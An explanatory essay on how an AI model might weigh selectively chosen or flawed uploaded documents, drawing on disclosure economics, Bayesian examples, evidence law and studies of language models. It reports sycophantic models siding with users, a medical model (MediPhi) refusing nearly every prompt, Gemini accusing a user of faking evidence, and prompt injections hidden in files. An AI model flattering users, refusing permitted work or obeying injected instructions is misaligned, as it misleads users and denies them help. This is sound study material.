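People often leave documents out without meaning to mislead anyone. Someone may withhold a bank statement because it shows payments to a therapist or a divorce lawyer. Old medical records can cost money and take weeks to arrive. A patient may upload only the latest scan, not knowing that the earlier ones matter. An applicant may send only proof of income because that is all the tenant asked for.

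How someone chose the documents matters more for interpreting them than why. An applicant who looks through a year of statements and sends the two with the highest balances gives a misleading picture, even if they think those months are typical. If they had sent the first two statements in a folder, they would have been about as likely to leave out a good month as a bad one.

### Why silence can be bad news

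Economists have an argument that selective disclosure should defeat itself. Imagine that used cars are split equally among good ones worth $8,000, fair ones worth $5,000, and poor ones worth $2,000. Every seller has a mechanic's report, which they can show or withhold but can't falsify. If a seller shows no report, buyers offer the average value of the cars whose sellers withhold theirs.

| Sellers who stay silent | What buyers offer them | Who would gain by showing the report |
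|---|---|---|
| Good, fair and poor | $5,000 | Sellers of good cars, who would get $8,000 |
| Fair and poor | $3,500 | Sellers of fair cars, who would get $5,000 |
| Poor only | $2,000 | Nobody |

Once the sellers of good cars show their reports, buyers lower their offer for a car without one to $3,500. That gives the sellers of fair cars a reason to show their reports too. Only the sellers of poor cars still withhold theirs, so buyers know that a car without a report is poor. This process is called unraveling.

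In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved the result for a general sales encounter and credited the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. A seller withholds a report only if buyers will then value the car at least as highly as they would after reading it. Buyers who reason correctly are right on average, so if they overvalue some silent sellers' cars, they must undervalue others, and the sellers of those undervalued cars would show their reports.

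As Milgrom acknowledges, the result depends on the strong assumption that buyers can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." An assistant can't verify that about an upload, so it would be wrong to treat every missing document as bad news.

### When the sender may have nothing to show

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't affect their firm's earnings. In the one most relevant to uploads, which Smith explains in a Stanford lecture, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a manager may have no information and no way to prove that they have none. People with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for people who have no information.

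Suppose there are 600 car sellers and only half have a mechanic's report. Of the 300 with a report, the 200 with good or fair cars show it and the 100 with poor cars don't. The silent group consists of those 100 and the 300 sellers without a report, whose cars are worth $5,000 on average. Buyers should offer a silent seller:

(300 × $5,000 + 100 × $2,000) / 400 = $4,250

Unraveling stops here. Sellers of fair cars still prefer to show their reports, because they get $5,000 with a report and $4,250 without one, but a seller who hides a poor report gets $2,250 more than the car is worth. Sellers who have no report get, on average, $750 less than their cars are worth, through no fault of their own.

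How much silence reveals depends on how likely the seller is to have a report:

| Sellers who have a report | Chance that a silent seller is hiding a poor one | Average value of a silent seller's car |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | $4,890 |
| 50% | 25% | $4,250 |
| 95% | 86% | $2,410 |
| 100% | 100% | $2,000 |

An assistant can apply the same reasoning to uploads. Banks usually produce a statement every month, so if an applicant sends statements for April and June, one for May almost certainly exists. Far fewer applicants have a reference from a previous landlord, so a missing reference is weaker evidence of a problem.

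Cost also limits unraveling, but only if it is high enough to offset the benefit of disclosure, as *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) points out. Suppose all the sellers have reports again, but showing one costs $1,600. The seller of a fair car would be left with $3,400 after showing the report, but would get $3,500 by staying silent like the sellers of poor cars. If showing it cost $100, the seller would still do so. Privacy can have the same effect, since an applicant with healthy finances might rather lose an apartment than let a stranger read about their medical treatment.

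### How people respond to missing and selected evidence

In experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, one player decided whether to reveal private information to another. The senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough about what was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders predicted the receivers' behavior accurately, which suggests that many withheld bad news because they expected receivers not to be skeptical enough.

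Disclosing one fact doesn't necessarily make people more suspicious about another that is withheld. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders had two attributes to disclose instead of one. They expected receivers to be more suspicious if they revealed only one of the two, but receivers weren't. Similarly, an applicant who proves a good income might not be asked about debts.

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, studied what happens when senders have more evidence than they can show. In their experiment, 414 students played a game in which the sender knew whether an urn was red or yellow and drew balls from it marked A to D. A was most common in the red urn and D in the yellow one. The sender could show the receiver at most one or three balls, depending on the version of the game. The more strongly the receiver believed that the urn was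 red, the more the sender earned.

When senders drew only as many balls as they could show, they showed about two-thirds of them. When they drew 10 or 50, they filled at least 95% of the places and showed better letters. When they could show three balls, the average grade, counting A as 4 and D or an empty place as 1, rose from 2.27 with three balls drawn to 3.24 with 10 and 3.54 with 50. The evidence looked more complete as it became more selective, so an assistant that only looks for blanks would miss much of this selection.

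Receivers became more skeptical as the pool grew, but not enough. Their mistakes were about as large with selected evidence as with concealed evidence, but selection did more damage overall because it was far more common. A minority of senders avoided deceiving the receiver and didn't show their best balls when the urn was yellow.

Selected evidence can still be informative if the receiver knows how large the pool was. Farina and colleagues calculated the correlation between a perfectly rational receiver's guesses and the urn's true colour, where 1 is a perfect match. It was 0.70 when the sender drew three balls and showed them all, 0.85 when the sender showed the best three of 10, and 0.24 when the sender showed the best three of 50. Drawing three As from the yellow urn is unlikely in 10 tries but likely in 50. The players were told the size of the pool, but an assistant usually has to ask.

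### One negative result chosen from three

A medical test shows how much selection can change an answer. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of having a condition before testing. The test is positive in 80% of people with the condition (its sensitivity) and negative in 90% of people without it (its specificity).

The patient takes the test once and uploads a negative result. People with the condition get a negative 20% of the time, so Bayes' rule gives:

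P(condition | one unselected negative) = (0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.06 / 0.69 = 8.7%

Now suppose the patient took three independent tests and uploaded one negative result because it was reassuring. The assistant should use the chance of getting at least one negative in three tries. That is 1 − 0.80³ = 0.488 for someone with the condition and 1 − 0.10³ = 0.999 for someone without it:

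P(condition | one negative chosen from three) = (0.30 × 0.488) / (0.30 × 0.488 + 0.70 × 0.999) = 0.1464 / 0.8457 = 17.3%

The uploaded page is the same in both cases, but the second patient is twice as likely to have the condition. Nearly half of people with the condition would get at least one negative result from three tests. With 10 tests, the patient's chance of having the condition would be about 28%, so the chosen negative would be almost no evidence against it.

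The 17% is an average over very different patients. The table divides everyone who could upload at least one negative by what all three of their tests showed:

| Results of the three tests | Share of these patients | Chance of the condition if the assistant sees all three |
|---|---|---|
| Three negative | 60.6% | 0.5% |
| Two negative, one positive | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| One negative, two positive | 15.9% | 85.9% |

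Seeing the other two results would therefore help far more than any adjustment to the probability.

The calculation assumes that a patient with several negatives would still upload only one. If the patient could easily upload all three results and knew that the reader expected them, the unraveling argument would apply. Someone with a second negative would show it, so a single negative would suggest that the other two results were positive, giving a chance of 86%. The tests may also not be independent. If the same feature of the patient's body makes every test miss the condition, repeating the test adds less to the chance of getting a negative, and the figure moves back toward 9%. An assistant should rarely give the user a precise "corrected" figure, because it seldom knows enough to choose among these assumptions.

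### The rule of completeness

Courts have long dealt with evidence that each side picks to help its own case. If one party introduces all or part of a statement, Rule 106 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, often called the rule of completeness, lets the opponent require any other part or statement that "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time" (Counsel Stack, *Federal Rules of Evidence*).

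Suppose a landlord sues a tenant for leaving without notice and reads out one line of her email: "I'm moving out on Friday." The next line is "As we agreed in March." The tenant's lawyer can insist that the court hear both lines together. Colorado has this rule, and its courts say it is meant to avoid a distorted picture created by "the selective introduction of evidence", according to the notes to *Colo. R. Evid. 106*.

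An amendment that took effect in December 2023 extended the federal rule to unrecorded spoken statements, as the Pennsylvania courts (2025) explain in comparing it with their own rule. The amendment also lets the opponent introduce the missing part over a hearsay objection, which would normally keep out many statements made outside court.

An assistant can borrow two features of the rule. The court hears the missing part immediately, before the first impression settles, and it hears only what it needs to consider the question fairly, not every document the party owns. But the rule relies on an opponent who knows what is missing. Because a chat has no opponent, the assistant has to ask for the missing part itself.

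Accusing someone of withholding evidence can also do harm. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, by Fluet and Lanzi, presents a mathematical model of a court in which one side can question the other to suggest that it withheld something relevant. Without proper safeguards, this questioning makes the court's decisions worse. The model concerns opponents in a trial, but it is a reason for an assistant to ask about a particular record instead of hinting that the user is hiding something.

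### Whether language models allow for one-sided evidence

No published experiment appears to have given an AI assistant genuine documents chosen to favour one side and measured whether it became less confident when it learned how they had been chosen. The nearest studies use arguments, personal accounts and data from games rather than uploaded documents.

*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that one-sided arguments steered models' answers to controversial two-sided questions toward the viewpoint the arguments supported, however the researchers presented them. Such a shift can be reasonable, since a good argument should have some effect. It is a mistake if the model treats the lack of counterarguments as a sign that none exist.

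*DLawBench* (2026) tests legal consultations, which are closer to the situation of a user with a dispute. Models often adopted the client's unverified account as their premise and then used their legal knowledge to support it. Their memos could cover the client's facts well but fail to correct disputed beliefs to match the court record. A model that knows more law may therefore just make a one-sided account more convincing.

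Personal conflicts show a similar pattern. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) gave GPT, Gemini and Claude models ambiguous social situations. Only 9 of 72 answers preserved the ambiguity. The others settled on an interpretation, although the models reached it in different ways. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared how a sycophantic model, which tends to agree with the user, and a non-sycophantic model discussed personal conflicts. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less and was much less likely to prompt the user to consider that person's perspective.

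*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that giving a model part of the correct evidence slightly raised its confidence. That was reasonable in the experiment, because the partial evidence was an accurate hint. But bank statements chosen to favour one side are also accurate, and a model that became more confident after reading them would be misled.

Models do better when the evidence is plainly irrelevant. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) replaced the evidence for 300 claims with evidence written for other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters still reached a verdict on 43 of the 300, and one with 27 billion did so on 21. Both declined to decide at least 85% of the time. Documents chosen to favour one side are probably harder to handle, because they are relevant to the question.

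*CausalGame* (2026) measured how selection bias in data affects the survival rate of AI agents in its games. The rate rose from 63.8% to 72.5% when the researchers removed the bias by sampling the data evenly. The agents evidently didn't fully correct for the bias, but the result doesn't show whether a warning would have helped.

The traditional remedy for one-sided evidence is to hear the other side. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, note that this principle is meant both to be fair to each party and to make the right answer more likely. They had AI advocates argue 15 difficult appeal cases before AI judges and found that how persuadable a judge seems depends on whether it hears one advocate or two.

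Even with both accounts, a model may favor the user. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this with 60 disputes. The researchers wrote both sides of each dispute and gave each model both accounts, changing only which party was the user and which account came first. The models could also consult a "blinded" version of themselves that lacked the biasing information, and they mostly deferred to it. A developer could similarly have a second model assess the documents without being told which side uploaded them. This would remove the pull toward the user, but the second model would still lack any documents that nobody uploaded.

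### Asking how someone chose the documents

The assistant should first ask how the documents were chosen. For the rental application, it could ask, "Did you request these two statements, or did the applicant choose which ones to send?" If the tenant asked for the two most recent statements for every account, the applicant had little choice about what to send. If she asked for "some bank statements", the applicant could choose from many, like a sender with 50 balls.

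When an assistant asks users whether they have other relevant documents, it should give a neutral reason for asking. It might ask a patient who uploads one negative result, "Have you had this test at any other time? Earlier results could change what this one means." The explanation gives the patient a reason to look for other results, whereas "Are you showing me everything?" sounds like an accusation.

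The assistant should then name the one record that would most change its conclusion. A good candidate probably exists, is reasonably easy to get and could point the other way:

| Question | What the assistant has | Record to ask for | Innocent reason it may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can this applicant afford the rent? | Two statements for one account | A statement for the account that receives $600 from it each month | The tenant didn't ask for it, or it shows private spending |
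| Do I have this condition? | One negative test | The results of any other tests for it | The patient thought only the latest one mattered |
| Did the landlord agree to waive the pet fee? | Two friendly emails | The rest of the conversation, especially the last message | The user searched for "pet" and saved the results |
| Is this shop a good buy? | Accounts for two profitable years | The most recent year's accounts | The accountant hasn't finished them |

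The $600 transfer gives the tenant something specific to ask about. Without such a clue, the assistant can suggest asking for a type of record, such as a credit report, which would list many of the applicant's debts.

Finally, the assistant should limit its conclusion to the documents it has. It might tell the tenant, "Based on these two statements, the applicant's income covers the $1,250 rent. I can't tell whether the applicant pays debts from another account. About $600 a month goes to an account ending in 8820, so a recent statement for that account would help most." This answers her question as far as the evidence allows without suggesting that the applicant has done anything wrong.

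If the applicant doesn't want to share the second statement, the tenant can offer to let them black out the names of shops and clinics but leave the dates, amounts and balances. This would protect much of the applicant's privacy, so a refusal would be somewhat more informative, though it still wouldn't prove that the account is overdrawn.

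## Deciding how far to believe what a document says

A genuine, complete and current document can still contain a false statement, because issuers make mistakes. Suppose a patient goes home after treatment for bleeding caused by esophagitis, an inflammation of the tube that carries food to the stomach. She downloads her discharge note from the hospital's website, uploads it and asks an assistant what to do at home. The note recommends cold milk to soothe the symptoms. Milk doesn't stop bleeding, and a patient who relies on it may wait too long to get help.

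The note would pass every check so far, so the assistant can catch the mistake only by judging the advice itself.

### Reporting a statement and endorsing it

An assistant reports a statement when it tells the user that the document contains it, and endorses the statement when it presents it as true or as its own advice. Here are two possible answers to the patient, both based on the same note.

The first is: "Take omeprazole every morning before breakfast, and drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms."

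The second is "Your discharge note lists two things to do at home: taking omeprazole every morning and drinking cold milk to soothe the symptoms. Omeprazole is a standard treatment that reduces stomach acid. Milk doesn't treat bleeding, so you should ask the hospital about that line before you rely on it. You need emergency care if you vomit blood or pass black stools."

In the first answer, the assistant endorses both recommendations, and the patient can't tell that either came from the note. In the second, it reports both but endorses only the one about omeprazole.

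Adding "according to your note" to the first answer wouldn't be enough. The patient asked what to do, so she would probably still take the mention of milk as advice. Leaving the milk out would also be a mistake, because she wouldn't learn that her note contains an error the hospital should correct.

An assistant doesn't need to attribute every sentence. When it writes "Your potassium is 4.1 mmol/L, which is normal", it reports a number and endorses an interpretation of it, and few readers would be confused. The distinction between reporting and endorsing matters most when the assistant has reason to doubt the document.

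### False recommendations in discharge notes

The cold-milk advice comes from a study that Omar, Sorin and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. Their institution, Mount Sinai, said in its announcement, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, that several models treated the advice as ordinary medical guidance.

That announcement gives the study's size as nine models and more than a million prompts. Most other accounts, including a *Lancet* summary in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, give 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

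*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* tested models on three sets of text. For the first, two physicians took real discharge notes and added one false recommendation to each. For the second, physicians selected 140 health myths from more than 760 posts on public forums. The third consisted of 300 invented clinical scenarios. The neutral version of the prompt asked the model to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information, so a model that accepted a false claim under that prompt did so even though it had been asked to look for errors.

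With this prompt, the models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports 46.1% for the discharge notes and 8.9% for the forum myths. Acceptance was also low for the invented scenarios. The separate rates are more useful than the overall figure, which depends on how many items of each kind the test contained.

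The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, versions of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models, and some models with extra medical training. GPT-4o did best, accepting 10.6% of the false claims overall, while the small model Gemma-3-4b-it accepted more than 60%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged above 45%, and those with more than 30 billion usually stayed below 25%.

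The models with medical training did consistently worse than the general ones, except for MediPhi. It accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer nearly every prompt.

These models are old, and the main chat assistants are now far more capable, so their rates are probably lower. But a patient who asks "What should I do at home?" doesn't tell the assistant to look for errors, so it may miss more of them.

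### Why official form raised acceptance

Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concludes that the wording of a claim influences these models more than its accuracy does, according to Mount Sinai. One likely reason is that clinical writing is usually accurate, so a model trained on a great deal of it may treat the style as a sign of truth. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* (2026) also cites research that found language models more "truth-biased" than people, meaning more inclined to assume a statement is true.

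But the gap between 46.1% and 8.9% probably exaggerates the effect of style, because the two sets contained different claims. The forum myths included putting garlic in the rectum, which sounds wrong in any style. The false recommendations in the notes were much milder, such as avoiding citrus before a laboratory test or dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate it, and each was a single line in an otherwise genuine note. The invented scenarios were clinical too, yet the models rarely accepted their false claims.

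Another part of the study is better evidence because the researchers changed only the wording around a claim. They repeated each prompt with ten kinds of faulty argument. Acceptance rose when the prompt added that a senior clinician had confirmed the claim, and when it warned that ignoring the claim could have serious medical consequences. Acceptance fell from about a third to about an eighth when the prompt said that many people supported the claim.

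The fall isn't necessarily an improvement, because every item contained a false claim and a model that became suspicious of everything would have scored better. The study has no false-alarm rate, so we can't tell whether the models would also have rejected sound advice.

The result for the senior clinician matters for uploads because a letterhead, a doctor's name and formal language can have the same effect. These features are some evidence of who issued the note, although a forger can copy them. They are much weaker evidence that milk treats bleeding. A developer could have a second model check each general medical claim separately, without the letterhead or the doctor's name. But it would not see the patient's history either, so it might flag advice that suits her unusual condition.

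In a commentary on the study, Cambridge psychologists Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko suggest training models on false health claims while explicitly instructing them to produce misinformation, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*. The models should then associate such claims with that instruction and be more likely to resist them when told to be helpful. Any such method also needs testing on true claims, because a model can learn to reject those as well.

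### Genuine documents that models reject

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 shortly before its release. The model had no internet access, its main training data ended in 2024, and it insisted that the year was still 2024. According to VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause*, when Karpathy offered proof, the model accused him of using fake images and engineered search results. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it accepted the date and apologized once it could get online.

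A model with this problem could reject a valid document. It might call a laboratory report from last week a forgery because the date is "in the future", or wrongly tell a tenant that her lease cites a law that doesn't exist.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, investigated what it calls "date confusion" in Gemini. Its test consists of 800 requests for summaries of documents dated 2026. The team traced much of the problem to fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example responses.

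The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with example responses. The trained model showed date confusion when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from the training data of Olmo, an openly available model.

Roughly 5–10% of the prompts mentioned dates. Using Gemini's responses for only those prompts was enough to cause the problem, and using Olmo's responses for them prevented it. But removing those prompts from the training data had almost no effect. As with missing images, a developer apparently has to show the model what to do with a recent document rather than just delete the bad examples.

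A model may also misjudge the current date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used verb tenses to estimate the year that each of 13 older models treated as the present. The estimates differed from the end of the models' training data by an average of 0.85 years. As a simple precaution, an app can tell the model today's date, though the model may still respond as if the date were different.

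Models can also be wrong about when their knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) asked models about events from successive weeks to find when their knowledge dropped off. Grok-4 could answer questions about events through late 2024 but gave its training cutoff as November 2023. An assistant that makes the same mistake can't reliably tell whether an unfamiliar event is too recent to be in its training data.

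*One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) measured how often models mistake real news for fabricated news. The researchers showed four models, including Claude Sonnet 5, one news passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated. On average, the models flagged 97.9% of the fabricated passages but also 45.7% of the real ones. The false-alarm rate ranged from 20% to 68% across models. If one passage in 50 were fabricated, only about 4% of the passages flagged at the average rates would be fabricated.

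Despite this suspicion, the models were often misled when they had to use the passages. When asked for a forecast after reading a fabricated article, they often cited the article's invented event as their reason. A model can therefore rely on a false document when answering a question about its subject, even if it doubts genuine documents when asked whether they are real.

A model's failure to recall a claim is evidence against it only if the model would probably recall the claim if it were true. Suppose a discharge note lists a drug approved last month. The model wouldn't recognize the name whether the drug was real or invented, so the failure is no evidence either way. If the note says that a common drug has been available without a prescription since 2010, the model should recall that if it is true, so failing to recall it is a better reason for doubt.

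An assistant with web search should look up the new drug. An assistant that can't search might tell the patient, "I don't recognize this medicine, possibly because it is new. A pharmacist can confirm what it is for." If a search finds nothing, the drug may still be real, because the register may be incomplete.

### When a document should override the model's knowledge

An assistant should judge each statement in a document separately, because the best source depends on the statement. A model's training doesn't supply a particular patient's potassium level or a particular tenant's rent. The laboratory measured the potassium, and the lease records the rent. Training data about other homes in the same part of Florida might suggest a rent closer to $1,800, but that is no reason to change the figure in the lease.

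A discharge note has no such advantage on general medicine. Whether milk stops bleeding doesn't depend on who the patient is, and the model was probably trained on many sources that are better on that question than one line in a note.

Probability can make the comparison more exact. Let *d* be how often documents of this kind are right about such a fact, and *m* how often the model's memory is right. If the two conflict, exactly one is right and their errors are unrelated, then:

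P(document is right) = d(1 − m) / [d(1 − m) + m(1 − d)]

Suppose official notices are right about filing deadlines 98% of the time, and the model is right only 90% of the time because deadlines change. When they disagree, the notice has an 84% chance of being right. Now suppose discharge notes are right about basic medical facts 98% of the time, and the model is right 99.5% of the time. When they disagree, the note has only a 20% chance of being right.

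These rates are only illustrative, and an assistant rarely knows the real ones, so looking up a current official source is usually better.

| Statement in the document | What should usually settle it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Potassium 5.9 mmol/L" | The document, after the assistant confirms the reading and the patient's name | The model has no other record of this patient |
| "The early-termination fee is $5,000" | The lease for what the parties agreed, and current law for whether the tenant owes it | A contract can contain a term that a court won't enforce |
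| "Cold milk soothes bleeding from esophagitis" | Well-established medical knowledge and a current medical source | The claim doesn't depend on this patient |
| "Take half the usual dose" | The document, unless the clinician or pharmacist corrects it | The doctor may know something that the assistant doesn't |
| "This medicine received approval last month" | A current official source | The model's training data may end too early |

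An assistant may need both the lease and state law to interpret one clause, such as the $5,000 fee. Suppose the tenant finds Addendum B, and it sets the fee at four months' rent. The assistant should report that amount because it is what she signed, but it shouldn't tell her that she owes $5,000, since that is twice Florida's cap.

The reduced dose is harder to judge because it combines a general fact with a decision about one patient. The assistant may be right about the usual dose, but the doctor may have halved it because the patient's kidneys clear the drug slowly. The assistant should report the dose as written rather than replace it with the usual one, say that it is lower than usual, and suggest confirming it with a pharmacist.

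Current models seem to defer to documents too readily on general claims. In the tests with outdated medical advice, GPT-5.5 abandoned most of its correct answers after reading the old recommendation. The forecasts in *One Fabrication Is Enough* show a similar weakness with recent news. Both tests used short passages chosen to conflict with the truth, so they don't show how often ordinary uploads cause the problem. They also don't cover facts about a particular patient or contract, where deferring to the document is usually right.

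Telling a model to separate facts about the user's case from general claims, and to check the general claims, targets the problem more directly than telling it to distrust all documents. Distrusting everything would be a poor remedy because, although the model might accept fewer false recommendations, it might also discount a correct potassium result.

### What AI companies tell their models about uploads

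OpenAI and Anthropic have each published rules for how their models should treat uploaded content. The rules are clearest about whether the assistant should follow instructions in a document.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025) ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the app developer's, then the user's. File attachments, quoted text and tool outputs have no authority by default, so the model must treat any instructions inside them as information.

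A user can give a document some authority. If the tenant says, "Fill in this form by following the instructions on page one", the assistant can follow them, but it still has to use judgment. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to follow security instructions on a company web page that someone has tampered with. The assistant notices that the instructions would turn off two-factor authentication and asks the user to confirm before changing anything.

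Pasted text is harder to handle than an attachment because it may have no clear boundary. OpenAI tells its models to work out which part of a message the user probably pasted and treat that part as a quotation.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants Claude to have, contains a similar rule. It classes a shared document as a "conversational input", along with search results and tool outputs. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't follow them directly, but should take their presence into account when deciding how to do what the user asked.

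The constitution also says that Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be skeptical of low-quality websites. This is sensible when the source is known, but with an upload, the assistant may know only what the source appears to be. The discharge-note study suggests that this appearance can have too much influence.

The *Model Spec* uses "untrusted" to mean that instructions in a file have no authority over the assistant, not that the file's contents are probably false. The line about milk is an instruction to the patient, so the assistant should report it to her as part of the note, whether or not the advice is sound.

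Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always follow these rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the *Model Spec* as partly a target, usually zero to three months ahead of how the models currently behave. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

Some files contain prompt injections, which are instructions meant for the AI and sometimes hidden from the person reading the page. An assistant should ignore these instructions, tell the user about them and continue with the original task if that is safe. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 resisted direct attacks better in OpenAI's tests, but still recommends requiring a person's approval before an assistant makes a payment or exports data.

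## Choosing whether to infer, ask, answer with conditions or decline

Suppose the tenant still hasn't found the last three pages of her lease, and she wants to know today what it would cost to move out early. The assistant has read the other nine pages correctly and knows they don't give the early-termination fee. It can infer the fee from those pages, ask her for the missing ones, give an answer that depends on what the missing pages contain, or decline.

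### Four responses to a missing fact

Inferring means filling a gap with the most likely value and carrying on. This is often right. If a lease for a Florida apartment gives the rent as "1,250" with no currency, the assistant should assume US dollars. People leave out such details because they expect a competent reader to supply them, and an assistant that asked about each one would be tiresome to use.

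Asking the user gets the actual fact instead of a guess. It works best when the user can find the answer in a minute or two, for example by getting a page from a drawer. But it takes the user's time, and some users may give up instead of replying.

A conditional answer gives the result for each likely value of the missing fact. If a hemoglobin result is normal for a woman but low for a man, the assistant can give both interpretations in one sentence. This works for two or three possibilities, but with ten, the user has to search a long list for the one that applies.

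Declining makes sense when nobody in the conversation can supply the missing fact and the possible answers differ too much to be useful. If a laboratory hasn't finished a potassium test, the assistant can't tell the patient whether their potassium is normal, though it can still explain the other results. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts a partial answer like this as abstention.

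An assistant that declines also leaves the decision to someone else. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* points out that the performance of the whole system, including whoever decides next, is then what matters. If the assistant won't discuss the fee, the tenant may ask the landlord, who benefits from a higher fee.

### When a question is worth asking

A simple rule is to ask when:

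*p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the missing fact would change the answer, *L* is the loss if the user acts on a wrong answer, and *c* is the burden of asking, including any delay. Multiplying *p* by *L* gives the expected loss, the average over many similar cases.

Asking helps only if the user can find the fact. If the chance that they can is *q*, asking prevents only that share of the expected loss, so the test becomes *p* × *q* × *L* > *c*. If the tenant has thrown the lease away and the landlord doesn't reply, *q* is close to zero and a conditional answer is better.

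The assistant rarely needs a precise value for *p*. If asking takes $10 worth of the tenant's time and a wrong answer would cost her $5,000, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 0.2% (10 / 5,000). Knowing how she plans to use the answer matters more, because a wrong figure could cost her thousands of dollars if she is about to give notice but little if she is only curious.

When the assistant asks a question also matters. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) separates essential questions from merely useful ones, and gives a low score to a model that asks an essential question too late to inform the decision. In the tenant's case, asking after she has given notice would be too late.

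### Models that predict hidden contract terms

The best evidence for inference comes from *Generative Gap Filling*, by law professors Arbel and Hoffman (2026). They took three contracts from US court records, hid one clause in each, and wrote a dispute that the clause would settle. In one, a musician canceled a concert after an injury and his agency still wanted its commission. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four outcomes.

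The 465 members of the public chose correctly 55% of the time. The 48 lawyers and judges, who had a median of 18.5 years in practice, scored 59%. Six AI models averaged 88%.

To test whether the result depended on those three contracts, the researchers repeated the experiment with 119 commercial contracts, most of them filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2026. The models scored 87%. Two of the models had finished training before 112 of the contracts were filed. They did as well on those 112 as on the full set, so they can't simply have memorized the clauses.

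Much of the models' success came from relying on what such contracts usually contain. The models still scored 68% when given only a contract's title and the dispute. Accuracy didn't fall on a law firm's fee agreement or a contract to supply bottles, but it fell almost to chance on the musician's contract. An assistant that infers a term in the tenant's lease may therefore be relying mostly on what other leases contain.

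This is a problem when the parties have agreed to something unusual. Across the 119 contracts, the models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual market or legal rule, but only 59.8% when it went against that rule. An AI model sorted the clauses into the two groups, so the figures are approximate. Accuracy was also about 60% when the researchers rewrote the three original contracts to favor the other side.

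Asking several models wouldn't reliably catch these errors. All six models missed the same five contracts, and on two of those they all gave the same wrong answer.

### Objections to inferring a term

Arbel and Hoffman also respond to critics of their earlier work on using AI to interpret contracts. James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein argued that no experiment can show whether an AI interpretation is correct, because legal meaning has no accessible ground truth. Hiding a clause avoids this problem because the parties' own words serve as the answer.

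Jonathan Choi objected that models' legal judgments depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and the choice of model. Using Choi's figures, Arbel and Hoffman calculate that rewording the prompt reversed GPT-4.1's verdict at most 3% of the time in two of five scenarios, but between 28% and 52% of the time in two others. They reply that human judgments vary at least as much. That defense is reasonable in court, where the alternative is a judge's inference, but it is less relevant to a tenant who could look at the missing page.

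The researchers themselves raise another objection. The parties had written the hidden clauses, so the rest of the contract may contain clues to them. In the musician's contract, for example, another section said that a cancellation doesn't affect the agency's right to commission. There may be fewer such clues if the parties never wrote a clause. This makes the results less applicable to many court cases but more applicable to uploads, because someone did write the missing page.

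In other ways, the tenant's question is harder than the test, because she can't give the assistant four outcomes to choose from. When models had to reconstruct a hidden provision in their own words, an AI grader marked 61% of the attempts correct, compared with 53% when they saw only a description of the dispute.

Exact amounts may be especially hard to infer. In the bottle contract, the models usually worked out that the buyer had to pay for the extra bottles. The researchers then asked at what price, and all 84 runs that had answered the first question correctly got this one wrong. In 81 of them, the model chose the price listed elsewhere in the contract. An assistant could likewise infer correctly that the tenant's lease has a termination fee and still get the amount wrong. The nine pages may also contain no clue about whether she signed the addendum, because that depends on what she did,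 not on how the landlord drafted the lease.

### The missing termination fee

Suppose the assistant infers that the tenant agreed to a fee of two months' rent and tells her that leaving will cost $2,500. If its accuracy is 88%, as in the main experiment, there is a 12% chance that it is wrong. If the landlord can then claim six months' rent, or $7,500, she would owe $5,000 more than she expected. Her expected loss is 0.12 × $5,000 = $600.

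Finding and photographing three pages might take her a few minutes. Even if that costs her $10, asking is worth 60 times what it costs. The table compares this with other gaps in the lease, using invented figures for the first two rows:

| Missing fact | Chance that the inference is wrong | Loss if it is wrong | Expected loss | Worth asking at a cost of $10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of the rent | 0.1% | $1,000 | $1 | No |
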